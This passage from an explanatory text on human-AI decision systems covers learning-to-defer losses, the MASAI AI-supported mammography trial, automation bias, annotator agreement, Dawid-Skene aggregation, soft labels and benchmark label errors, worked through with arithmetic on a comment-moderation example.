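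This loss jumps between fixed values, so it has no useful gradient. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the usual substitute, which Mozannar and Sontag derived in 2020. The network gets one extra output, "defer", and the softmax spreads probability over the classes and this output together. The training loss becomes

loss = −ln p(correct class) − [person right] × ln p(defer).

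Suppose the network gives 0.40 to "not abusive", 0.35 to "abusive" and 0.25 to "defer", and the correct label is "abusive". If the moderator also answered "abusive", the gradient on the three scores is (0.80, −0.30, −0.50), so the scores for "abusive" and "defer" both rise. If the moderator was wrong, the second term disappears and the gradient is (0.40, −0.65, 0.25), so the score for "defer" falls.

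Over many examples, the "defer" output comes to reflect how often the person is right. For example, suppose a kind of comment is harmless 70% of the time and moderators classify it correctly 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs for the two classes and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. These add up to 1.9, so the probabilities are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" has the highest probability, so the comment goes to a moderator. This happens only when the person's accuracy is higher than the true probability of the most likely class, which is Chow's rule with c at zero.

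### Why more experts can make the system worse

A website with several moderators could give the network a "defer" output for each of them, so that it learns who is best at what. Liu and colleagues found that this often hurts performance, even though in principle the system can ignore anyone who doesn't help.

The same arithmetic causes this. The standard loss adds a term for every expert who got the example right, so the outputs are now proportional to the class probabilities and to each expert's accuracy. With ten moderators who are each right 90% of the time, the class probabilities add up to 1 and the accuracies to 9, for a total of 10. The outputs for the two classes therefore shrink from 0.37 and 0.16 to 0.07 and 0.03. The lead of "not abusive" falls from 0.21 to 0.04, and a network with limited training data can easily get the order wrong. The classifier becomes less accurate, and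 so does the whole system on the cases it keeps.

To test this, Liu and colleagues simulated "dog experts" for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Each added expert covered new breeds, so the best possible accuracy could only rise. The table shows the whole system's error for two common versions of the loss, with and without the researchers' proposed correction.

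| Training loss | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| Cross-entropy, corrected | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| One-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| One-vs-all, corrected | 42.4% | 42.3% |

For each training example, the correction counts only the expert to whom the network already gives the highest score among those who got the example right. This keeps the total from exceeding 2, however many experts there are. The problem also appeared with human experts. On Chaoyang, an image dataset, the system's error with the cross-entropy loss rose from 1.3% with two experts to 3.4% with eight. With the correction, the error still rose, but only to 2.0%.

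### Asking for information instead of a verdict

Even a perfect hand-over rule has a limit, because either the person or the model gives the answer and the other's information is not used. Pugnana and colleagues show this with a small example. There are two features, each 0 or 1, and each of the four combinations is a separate class. The model receives only one feature, such as a summary of a patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the other, such as something the patient said. Each can rule out two classes but has to guess between the remaining two, so accuracy is 50% whoever gets the case. A model that receives the doctor's feature as an extra input can identify the combination and is right every time.

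The 50% limit depends on both the doctor and the machine guessing evenly. Suppose the doctor always assumes that the machine's feature is 0. He is then right whenever it is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1. The machine has access to this feature, so it could hand over the decision when the feature is 0 and guess when it is 1, for an accuracy of 75%, still well short of 100%. A bigger weakness of the example is that real doctors can usually read the vital signs too, so less information is lost.

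Another verdict from a moderator on the chess comment would settle little, but a moderator who looks up the two men's earlier messages could tell the model that they are friends. Pugnana and colleagues call this approach learning to ask. The developer trains one model on the ordinary input and a second, enriched model that also receives whatever the person supplies, such as a verdict, a degree of certainty or a missing fact. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the person's verdict.

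They also derive the best rule for a limited budget. For each input, compute

benefit = expected loss of the ordinary model − expected loss of the enriched model.

The system should ask a moderator when the benefit of asking is above a threshold, which depends on how many comments moderators can review. If they can review 10% of the comments, the system should ask about the 10% with the largest benefit, excluding any with a benefit of zero or less. A comment whose expected loss would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 with the moderator's information therefore comes before one whose expected loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.40, even though the model is less sure about the second.

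The experiments only partly support the idea. In an artificial task with four features, two were given to the machine and two to a simulated expert. Learning to ask clearly beat learning to defer when the system consulted the expert on more than half of the cases. The researchers then tested both methods on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each with findings from at least three physicians. Learning to ask did no better than learning to defer when the enriched model received a single healthy-or-not verdict. Accuracy rose by up to about 5% when the model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, with the largest gain when the system asked for input on 90% of the images.

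Part of that gain may come from the number of doctors, because the shares summarise the opinions of three or more, whereas the system that learned to defer got one simulated verdict. The experiment doesn't show how much a more detailed answer from a single doctor would have added.

### When nobody checks the model's guesses

These training methods need past cases with known answers. A new system may have none, and once it is running, it may never receive feedback on whether its guesses were right. If the network wrongly passes a comment and nobody complains, the error goes unnoticed and can't be used for training.

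*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies the strictest version of this problem. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the system either pays an expert for the correct label or guesses and gets no feedback. Each input is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text and that can be treated as a point in space.

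Their most cautious method asks a person unless it can deduce the label. For example, each comment might have a single number from 0 to 1, with all comments above some unknown boundary being abusive. Moderators have labelled the comments at 0.1 and 0.4 harmless and those at 0.7 and 0.9 abusive. A new comment at 0.3 lies between two harmless ones, so it must be harmless. A comment at 0.55 could be either, so the system asks a moderator, and the answer halves the uncertain gap from 0.3 to 0.15. If each comment has several numbers, the method draws the smallest convex shape around the labelled points of each class and asks about anything outside these shapes.

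With one dimension, the total cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so a million comments need roughly twice as many expert calls as a thousand. With d dimensions, the bound is that logarithm raised to the power d. At ten dimensions, the bound allows about 1,000 times as many calls for 1,000 times as many comments, which is no saving. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a version with an adjustable threshold that also guesses outside the shapes. It had lower total costs than the alternatives they tested on question-answering data, but it can make mistakes.

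The cautious method never misclassifies an input, provided that the expert is always right and every class fills a convex region. The second condition is a strong assumption. If the embedding of an insult without swear words is surrounded by those of harmless comments, the system will classify it as harmless without asking the expert, and no later feedback will correct the rule.

Some systems do find out whether the action they took was right. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, assume this kind of feedback and let the experts' availability and reliability change over time. Their system occasionally picks an action at random to learn how good its neglected options are. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the system's average disadvantage compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. At the guaranteed rate,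 this disadvantage becomes about ten times smaller when the number of decisions grows a thousandfold.

People's reliability changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In Chow's rule, h rises as the person tires, so a case worth deferring at eight o'clock may not be worth deferring at noon.

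Their system keeps track of this with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Before each decision, the network receives the expert's latest known result, right or wrong, on a case the system handed over. The researchers tested the system on small photographs with three simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell as that of three real annotators had. Switching from ordinary learning to defer to this system raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with one expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% with another and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. In another test, the system sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, and the experts' accuracy followed invented patterns of fatigue and practice. The gains there were about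 one percentage point.

Most of the improvement came from learning how the expert's performance usually changes over a session. Without feedback on the expert's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. A website whose moderators reliably get worse after three hours could therefore get much of the benefit by tracking only how long they have been working. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired moderator, it can't detect that he has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing him a case to check.

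### Deferral in medical screening

The best evidence from practice comes from medicine. In 2023, a team led by Google researchers published CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a medical AI model's reading or leave the case to clinicians. It uses past cases with a known model score, clinician decision and true diagnosis to learn the range of scores in which clinicians are more reliable than the model. The combination did better than either the clinicians or the model alone on archived scans for breast cancer and tuberculosis. But a test on archived scans can't show how radiologists behave when they work with such a system every day.

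The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast screening in practice. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but several countries have too few experienced radiologists to keep this up. In MASAI, an AI model scored each examination in the intervention group from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's findings as they read. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

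This form of deferral is cautious because a person still looked at every image, and the model determined only whether a second person would too. It reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, based on about 105,900 women. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. It used these later diagnoses as its external reference.

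| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The measured ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its aim. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reported a 12% reduction in these cancers, but there were 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

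The higher sensitivity is stronger evidence, but it needs interpretation. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, in groups of almost the same size. Interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the 76 extra cancers would presumably have come to light more than two years later or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of benefit rather than unnecessary diagnosis. Only longer follow-up can confirm that.

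The trial also can't separate the effect of the hand-over rule from that of showing radiologists the AI's findings. The saving in work must come from the single readings. The extra cancers were more likely found because radiologists saw the AI's findings, since removing a reader is not a plausible way to find more.

Confident errors are also a problem here. In a separate retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older of two versions gave only 45% of interval cancers the top score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single radiologist. Some of these tumours were probably not yet visible on the image, so a second reader would not have caught them all.

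The trial covered one country, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Results elsewhere may differ, because both m and h depend on the setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI models that read mammograms on their own and concludes that their accuracy varies too much for a new programme to rely on the average without local tests. England has since launched a trial that is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

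### Automation bias

Chow's rule assumes that the person judges the case independently. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first tends to lean towards it, an effect known as automation bias. In an experiment Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct, although the most experienced were affected least.

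A simple model shows how much this matters for deferral. Suppose that a moderator adopts the network's verdict without further thought in a share a of cases and judges the rest independently. His chance of error is then

a × m + (1 − a) × h.

With m at 0.20, h at 0.10 and a at 0.5, this comes to 0.15. Adding 0.05 for asking the moderator gives 0.20, the same as leaving the comment to the network. Asking a moderator who goes along with the network half the time therefore has no net benefit. The people running the website may not notice, because their records will show the moderator and the network agreeing more often, which looks like evidence that both are right.

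The most direct remedy is to let people decide before they see the model's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first readings independent of the AI, but unlike MASAI's rule it doesn't reduce their number. It also withholds the AI's findings during those readings, and seeing such findings may be what helped radiologists find more cancers in MASAI.

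The website could show moderators each comment without the network's classification, record their answers, and send a comment to a second moderator only when the first disagrees with the network. Adding a written justification from the model is less reliable, since persuasive text can also convince people of a wrong answer.

If moderators have to see the verdict, the website can at least measure how much it influences them. It could take comments with known labels, attach a wrong verdict to some of them and show the others without a verdict. If moderators are wrong on 10% of the comments without a verdict and on 55% of those with a wrong one, a is 0.5 in the model above, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. When the website applies Chow's rule, it should use the error rate of moderators who have seen the verdict, not the lower rate they achieve alone.

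## Collecting human judgements and training on them

Once a comment reaches the moderators, the website's operators have to decide how many moderators should label it, what to tell them and how to handle conflicting answers. The operators must then turn the answers into training data for the network.

### How many annotators?

The right number of votes per item depends on what the labels are for. If the website needs only the right class and its moderators are reliable, a few votes are enough. When three moderators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time, and the majority of five is right 99% of the time. Majority voting helps much less when moderators are less reliable. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 65% of the time and the majority of five 68%.

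Measuring how people are divided takes many more votes. If a share p of all moderators would call a comment abusive, the share in a random panel of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 7 to 3 vote therefore estimates a 70% share with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145, or about 14 points. If moderators were split exactly in half, a panel of ten would still produce a vote at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. For a 70% share, the standard error falls to 6.5 points with 50 votes and 4.6 points with 100.

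Some researchers have paid for panels of that size. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. One study collected 50 judgements on each of nearly 500 sentence pairs, and the other, ChaosNLI, collected 100 on each of about 3,000. People still disagreed on most of the ChaosNLI pairs.

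Asking two moderators, and calling in more only if they disagree, is cheaper but misses many comments that divide moderators. If 70% of moderators consider a comment harmless, the first two will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the records will show no dispute.

### Writing the instructions

Annotators can be told to apply one rule or to report their own reading. Röttger and colleagues called these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches in 2022. The website would use the prescriptive approach if it has a written policy and wants to enforce it consistently, and the descriptive approach if it wants to know how its users would react. If the instructions don't specify an approach and say only "mark abusive comments", one moderator will apply the policy to the chess comment and another will ask himself whether he would be offended, and nobody will be able to interpret their disagreement.

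Under the prescriptive approach, the instructions should settle the borderline cases the developer can foresee, such as whether a joke between friends counts and whether moderators should read the earlier messages. A trial on 100 comments will reveal others. If moderators agree much more after the developer rewrites an unclear rule, the old wording caused the disagreement.

The answer form matters too, because a moderator who has to choose between two classes will guess when he doesn't understand a comment, and the guess looks like any other vote. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let annotators choose several labels or "I don't know", and asked for a one-sentence explanation of each label. The annotators chose "I don't know" 331 times across 500 items.

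### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of comments on which two moderators agree, but it can look high by chance when one class is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two moderators label the same 100 comments. They both pass 85, both call 5 abusive, and disagree on the other 10, with each moderator calling 5 of those abusive. They agree on 90% of the comments. But each calls only 10% of the comments abusive, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had called half of the comments abusive, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can come from a rare class as well as from careless moderators.

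Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing votes, and it can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. Weber-Genzel and colleagues needed that last feature because an annotator who chose "true" and "open" partly agrees with one who chose only "open". Their four annotators reached an alpha of 0.35.

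### Adjudication, and telling error from ambiguity

In ordinary adjudication, annotators discuss a disputed item until they settle on one label, or a senior colleague decides. This gives the website a decision to act on, but any label that changes counts as an error, even when the disagreement reflected a real difference in interpretation.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues replaced the discussion with a second round of judging. At least a month after the labelling, each annotator saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it. In one item, newspaper inserts can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence and as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator had answered "true" and another "false", but both later rejected their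 own explanations, which left "open" as the only valid label.

The 500 items began with a total of 878 different labels. The annotators withdrew 129 of these, about 15%, and alpha rose to 0.50. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so the annotators stood by much of their disagreement. A stricter test, which kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted its explanation, left 642 labels and an alpha of 0.69. The higher alpha is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the test removes minority readings by design.

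These items came from a set chosen for earlier disagreement, so ordinary data should be less ambiguous. The procedure also takes a lot of time. Each annotator worked for about 41 hours, which comes to nearly 20 minutes of labour per item. The website could do something similar on a small sample by showing moderators their own disputed verdicts a few weeks later. A moderator who reverses himself probably made a mistake the first time, whereas one who gives the same answer for the same reason reads the item differently.

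*From Ground Truth to Measurement* analysed the same 500 items with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each item, the habits of each annotator and the tendency of particular pairs to accept each other's reasoning. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 for judges' strictness, 0.97 for items and 0.48 for pairs. The paper concludes that a separate truth for each annotator fits the task better than a single shared one. The evidence looks more mixed, because items mattered almost as much as judges, a strict judge doesn't necessarily read a sentence differently from a lenient one, and the study compared only four people. The paper also acknowledges that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut.

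### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives every moderator the same weight. Suppose one who is right 90% of the time chooses class A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose class B. If both classes were equally likely beforehand and the moderators err independently, each vote multiplies the odds by one factor. The first moderator is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely to answer A when A is true as when B is. Each of the others is only 0.4/0.6 times as likely to answer B when A is true. The odds for A are therefore

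9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1,

and the majority is probably wrong. It would take six of the weaker moderators to outweigh the stronger one. The starting odds matter too. If A is "abusive" and only one comment in ten is abusive, the result drops to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

This calculation requires each moderator's accuracy, which the website may not know. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together:

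1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each comment.
2. Treat these labels as true, and count how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each answer to comments of that class.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability of each label, as in the calculation above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl label 100 comments, half of them abusive, and each moderator is equally accurate on both classes. All three agree on 60 comments. Carl is alone against the other two on 25, Ben on 10 and Anna on 5. Measured against the majority, Anna is right 95% of the time, Ben 90% and Carl 75%. On the five comments where Anna stands alone, the odds that she is right are 19 × 1/9 × 1/3 = 0.70, a probability of 41%. The next round counts her as 41% right on those comments, which raises her estimated accuracy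 slightly and lowers the others'. The probability then rises to 49%, to 53% in the round after that, and eventually settles at 79%, with estimated accuracies of 98% for Anna, 86% for Ben and 71% for Carl. The method now overrules the majority on all five comments. It can do this without any gold labels because Ben and Carl each agree with Anna more often than they agree with each other.

That reasoning fails if Ben and Carl make the same mistakes. If both learned from a faulty example in the instructions, they would agree on wrong answers, and the method would give their votes more weight. It also assumes that each comment has one true label. If only one moderator recognised a slur against his own community, he would look inaccurate, and the method would discount his votes.

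### Is disagreement noise or information?

On some tasks, treating disagreement as noise around a true label works well. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which CIFAR-10H is based. Each set matched the official classes on only 82% to 83% of the images. Networks trained on 40,000 images with these labels classified 84.5% to 90% of other images correctly, making them more accurate than their human teachers. Ordinary training reached 85%, and most of the methods designed for noisy labels did better. A network can outperform its teachers when their mistakes are scattered, because such mistakes have no pattern for it to learn.

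Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes a single truth even where people's judgements are subjective or several answers are plausible. She argues that this affects how developers collect data and how they train and evaluate models. Some support for her view comes from tasks that look objective. According to Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, a 2014 study by Plank and two colleagues found that disagreements over parts of speech were systematic and had linguistic reasons. Kang and Mussmann also report that on ChaosNLI, models were almost perfect on high-agreement examples and no better than chance on low-agreement ones.

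The two sides disagree mainly about whether the doubt would disappear if annotators had more time, more information or a clearer rule. For digits and animals it usually would, so the single-truth view fits. It also fits a disease that a biopsy can confirm, however much doctors disagree about the scan. For offensiveness, politeness and sentiment, two careful people can have the same information and still differ, so the data should record their disagreement. Natural language inference is a mixed case. In the same 500 items, the Weber-Genzel study found both errors that were withdrawn and differences that remained.

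Under either view, the website still has to publish the chess comment or remove it. If it keeps the votes, it can choose how much disagreement to tolerate, for example by removing a comment only when at least 70% of moderators object.

### Training on soft labels

Soft labels carry the split into training. Suppose that 70% of moderators pass a comment and 30% object, and that the network gives probability q to "not abusive". The cross-entropy loss is

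loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. If the developer replaces the 70/30 split with the majority label, the loss becomes −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1.

| q | Loss with a 70/30 target | Loss with a hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

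Singh and colleagues explain that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the human votes plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the distribution of votes and the network's predicted distribution and is zero only when the two are identical. Training can't change the votes, so it can reduce the loss only by bringing the predictions closer to them.

The developer can train on individual votes instead of fractions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random for each example on every pass gives the same gradient on average as training on the fractions. Once the network's probabilities match the split in votes, the gradients from opposing votes cancel out, as they did for the friendly insults in active learning.

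#### How Peterson and colleagues built and used CIFAR-10H

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of the idea. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people disagree about them. Each of 2,571 online workers classified 200 images by clicking one of ten class names, whose positions changed from worker to worker. After every 20 images, workers saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. This left 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images, with 47 to 63 per image. Workers earned $1.50 for about 15 minutes, so each judgement cost less than one cent.

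The researchers trained eight network designs on the vote shares and, for comparison, the original single labels. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar pictures, in which zebras, for example, counted as horses. The loss fell by 29% on the first set and 38% on the second, mainly because the networks were much less confident when they were wrong.

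Peterson and colleagues attribute the gains to the human uncertainty itself and not just to softer targets. Their comparison with mixup only partly supports this. Mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels, which also produces soft targets but uses no extra votes. For the DenseNet design, the loss against people's votes was 0.59 with hard labels, 0.36 with mixup and 0.32 with human soft labels, so mixup achieved most of the improvement. For the VGG design, the losses were 0.54, 0.47 and 0.34, so human votes mattered much more.

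CIFAR-10H also limits how much soft labels can help. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) notes that untrained annotators can classify most of its images reliably. For those images, the soft label is almost the same as the hard one.

#### What later studies found

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10H with a single design and ten runs per method. In the table below, label smoothing means moving the same small amount of probability from the labelled class to the others on every image.

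| Training target | Loss against people's votes | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 85.7% | 7.0 points |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% | 6.0 points |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 88.2% | 9.8 points |
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 86.9% | 1.9 points |

Mixup gave the most accurate networks but also the worst calibrated. Training on soft labels gave far better calibration, so soft labels are the better choice for a website that uses the network's confidence to decide when to defer.

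When the researchers cut the number of votes to five per image, soft labels gave a loss of 0.59, still well below the 0.73 from reducing about 50 votes to a majority label. The two figures come from separate sets of runs, but the gap is large. Drawing single votes did slightly better than soft labels when votes were scarce, with a loss of about 0.56. That difference may be noise, because it rests on five runs per setting and isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each image also needed its own vote shares. When the researchers shuffled them between images, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing.

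Soft labels improve a model's accuracy less reliably than they improve its predicted probabilities. Singh and colleagues found that soft labels reduced the divergence between a model's predictions and people's votes by an average of 32% across three datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI but was unchanged on a politeness dataset and a harder subset of CIFAR-10H.

### Weighting errors by how far people agreed

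The votes can also change how a developer counts errors. Ordinary accuracy treats a wrong verdict on a comment that divided the moderators 6 to 4 like one on a comment where all ten agreed. Kang and Mussmann propose weighting each error by

cost = |ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1))|.

A 10 to 0 vote has a cost of ln 11 = 2.40, a 6 to 4 vote has a cost of ln(7/5) = 0.34, and an even split has a cost of 0. Normalized excess cost is the total cost of the wrong answers divided by the total cost of all examples. Suppose moderators are unanimous on 80 comments and split 6 to 4 on 20, and the network misclassifies 2 of the first group and 8 of the second. Its error rate is 10%, but its normalized excess cost is 7.5/198.6 = 3.8%.

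On a large collection of online comments, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, so most of its errors were on disputed comments. On pictures of turkeys that people had checked for injuries, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. Normalized excess cost ranked methods almost exactly as the error rate did, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, so it is more useful for judging how serious a model's errors are than for choosing between models.

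Kang and Mussmann also tried using the costs in training, by giving clear-cut examples more weight or showing them more often, but no method helped consistently. Weighting the loss cut the excess cost by 14.5% on the turkeys but raised it by 6.6% on pictures of plants. A language model's confidence could not replace the votes either. On 500 comments, its rank correlation with people's margin of agreement was only 0.09.

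The main objection is that agreement may reflect who was asked. If a panel includes nobody from the group that a comment insults, it may unanimously judge the comment acceptable, and the measure then gives its highest penalty to a network that correctly calls the comment abusive. If the panel includes one such person, the comment counts as ambiguous and an error on it receives a smaller penalty. Kang and Mussmann therefore recommend using a diverse panel and checking whether low agreement is concentrated in comments about particular groups.

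### Errors in benchmark labels

All of these comparisons depend on gold labels, which also contain mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning, which compares a trained network's predictions with the labels and flags examples where the network confidently predicts another class. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. If fewer than three supported the original label, the researchers counted it as an error.

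They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings. But their definition of an error includes examples on which the workers couldn't agree, as the breakdown for four of the sets shows.

| Test set | Size | Errors | Another label clearly right | Both labels fit | Neither fits | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
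| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

The researchers put ImageNet's error rate at 5.8%, but counting only clear mistakes lowers it to 2.9%. For the film reviews, which people sort into positive and negative, the same restriction lowers the rate from 2.9% to 0.7%. Much of what the audit found was ambiguity that a single label couldn't express.

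Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled images, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often than smaller ones, because they had learned the systematic mistakes in the data.

The true rates may also be higher than the audit found, since people checked only the examples that a network had flagged. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested this on a collection of scanned documents. A direct review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The mistakes in this collection were frequent and consistent, so a network trained on the labels learned the mistakes and did not flag them as unusual.

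Label errors are concentrated in benchmarks built from examples that models get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, and a model classifies 90% of the other 950 correctly. It will fail on 95 of those and appear to fail on the 50 mislabelled ones, so about a third of its apparent failures are label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models often misclassify, and used human checks to estimate that 41% had label problems. On a similar set, ImageNet-A, models used as judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found.

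Recent audits of tests for language models report error rates from a few per cent to about half. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimated error rate of 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and notes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, revised 28 of its 89 tasks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a 2025 audit of a medical calculation benchmark, used an automated reviewer that flagged 26.6% of the test answers as likely errors. *SALUS* (2026) mentions two audits of BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. One found 106 errors (6.9%) and the other found 768 (50.1%). These figures imply that both counts are out of the same 1,534 questions, so most of the difference must come from how the auditors searched and what they counted as errors.

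Who decides what counts as an error matters most when the labels record preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. One language model classified 191 of 450 flagged choices as errors, but a majority of three models confirmed only 118. No person reviewed them, and a human preference isn't necessarily a mistake because a model classifies it as one.

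Flagging is still an efficient way to find labels to repair. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flagged items on which models' answers didn't fit their general ability. Of these items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also warns that developers copy old labels, including errors, into new benchmarks, so repairing the original may not fix the copies.

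However, a flagged sample can't show how common errors are overall. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. It acknowledges that the overall error rate is unknown and that only a random audit would establish it. For the website, five moderators could relabel 200 random test comments without seeing the existing labels. If they found 12 clear errors, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

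## Finding out which rule the network has learned

Even perfect gold labels can leave a network with the wrong rule. The labels on the website's old comments fit both a swear-word rule and an attack rule, which differ only on polite abuse and friendly swearing:

| Comment | Swear-word rule | Attack rule |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a damn idiot" | Abusive | Abusive |
| "See you at the match" | Not abusive | Not abusive |
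| "People like you should never have children" | Not abusive | Abusive |
| "That was a damn good game" | Abusive | Not abusive |

A test set drawn from the old comments contains only the first two kinds, so a network that learned the swear-word rule would get every test example right. If 20 of the 10,000 new comments are polite insults and 80 are friendly comments with swear words, the network would get all 100 of these wrong and still score 99%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the kind of example where the network does worst, which in this case is 0%.

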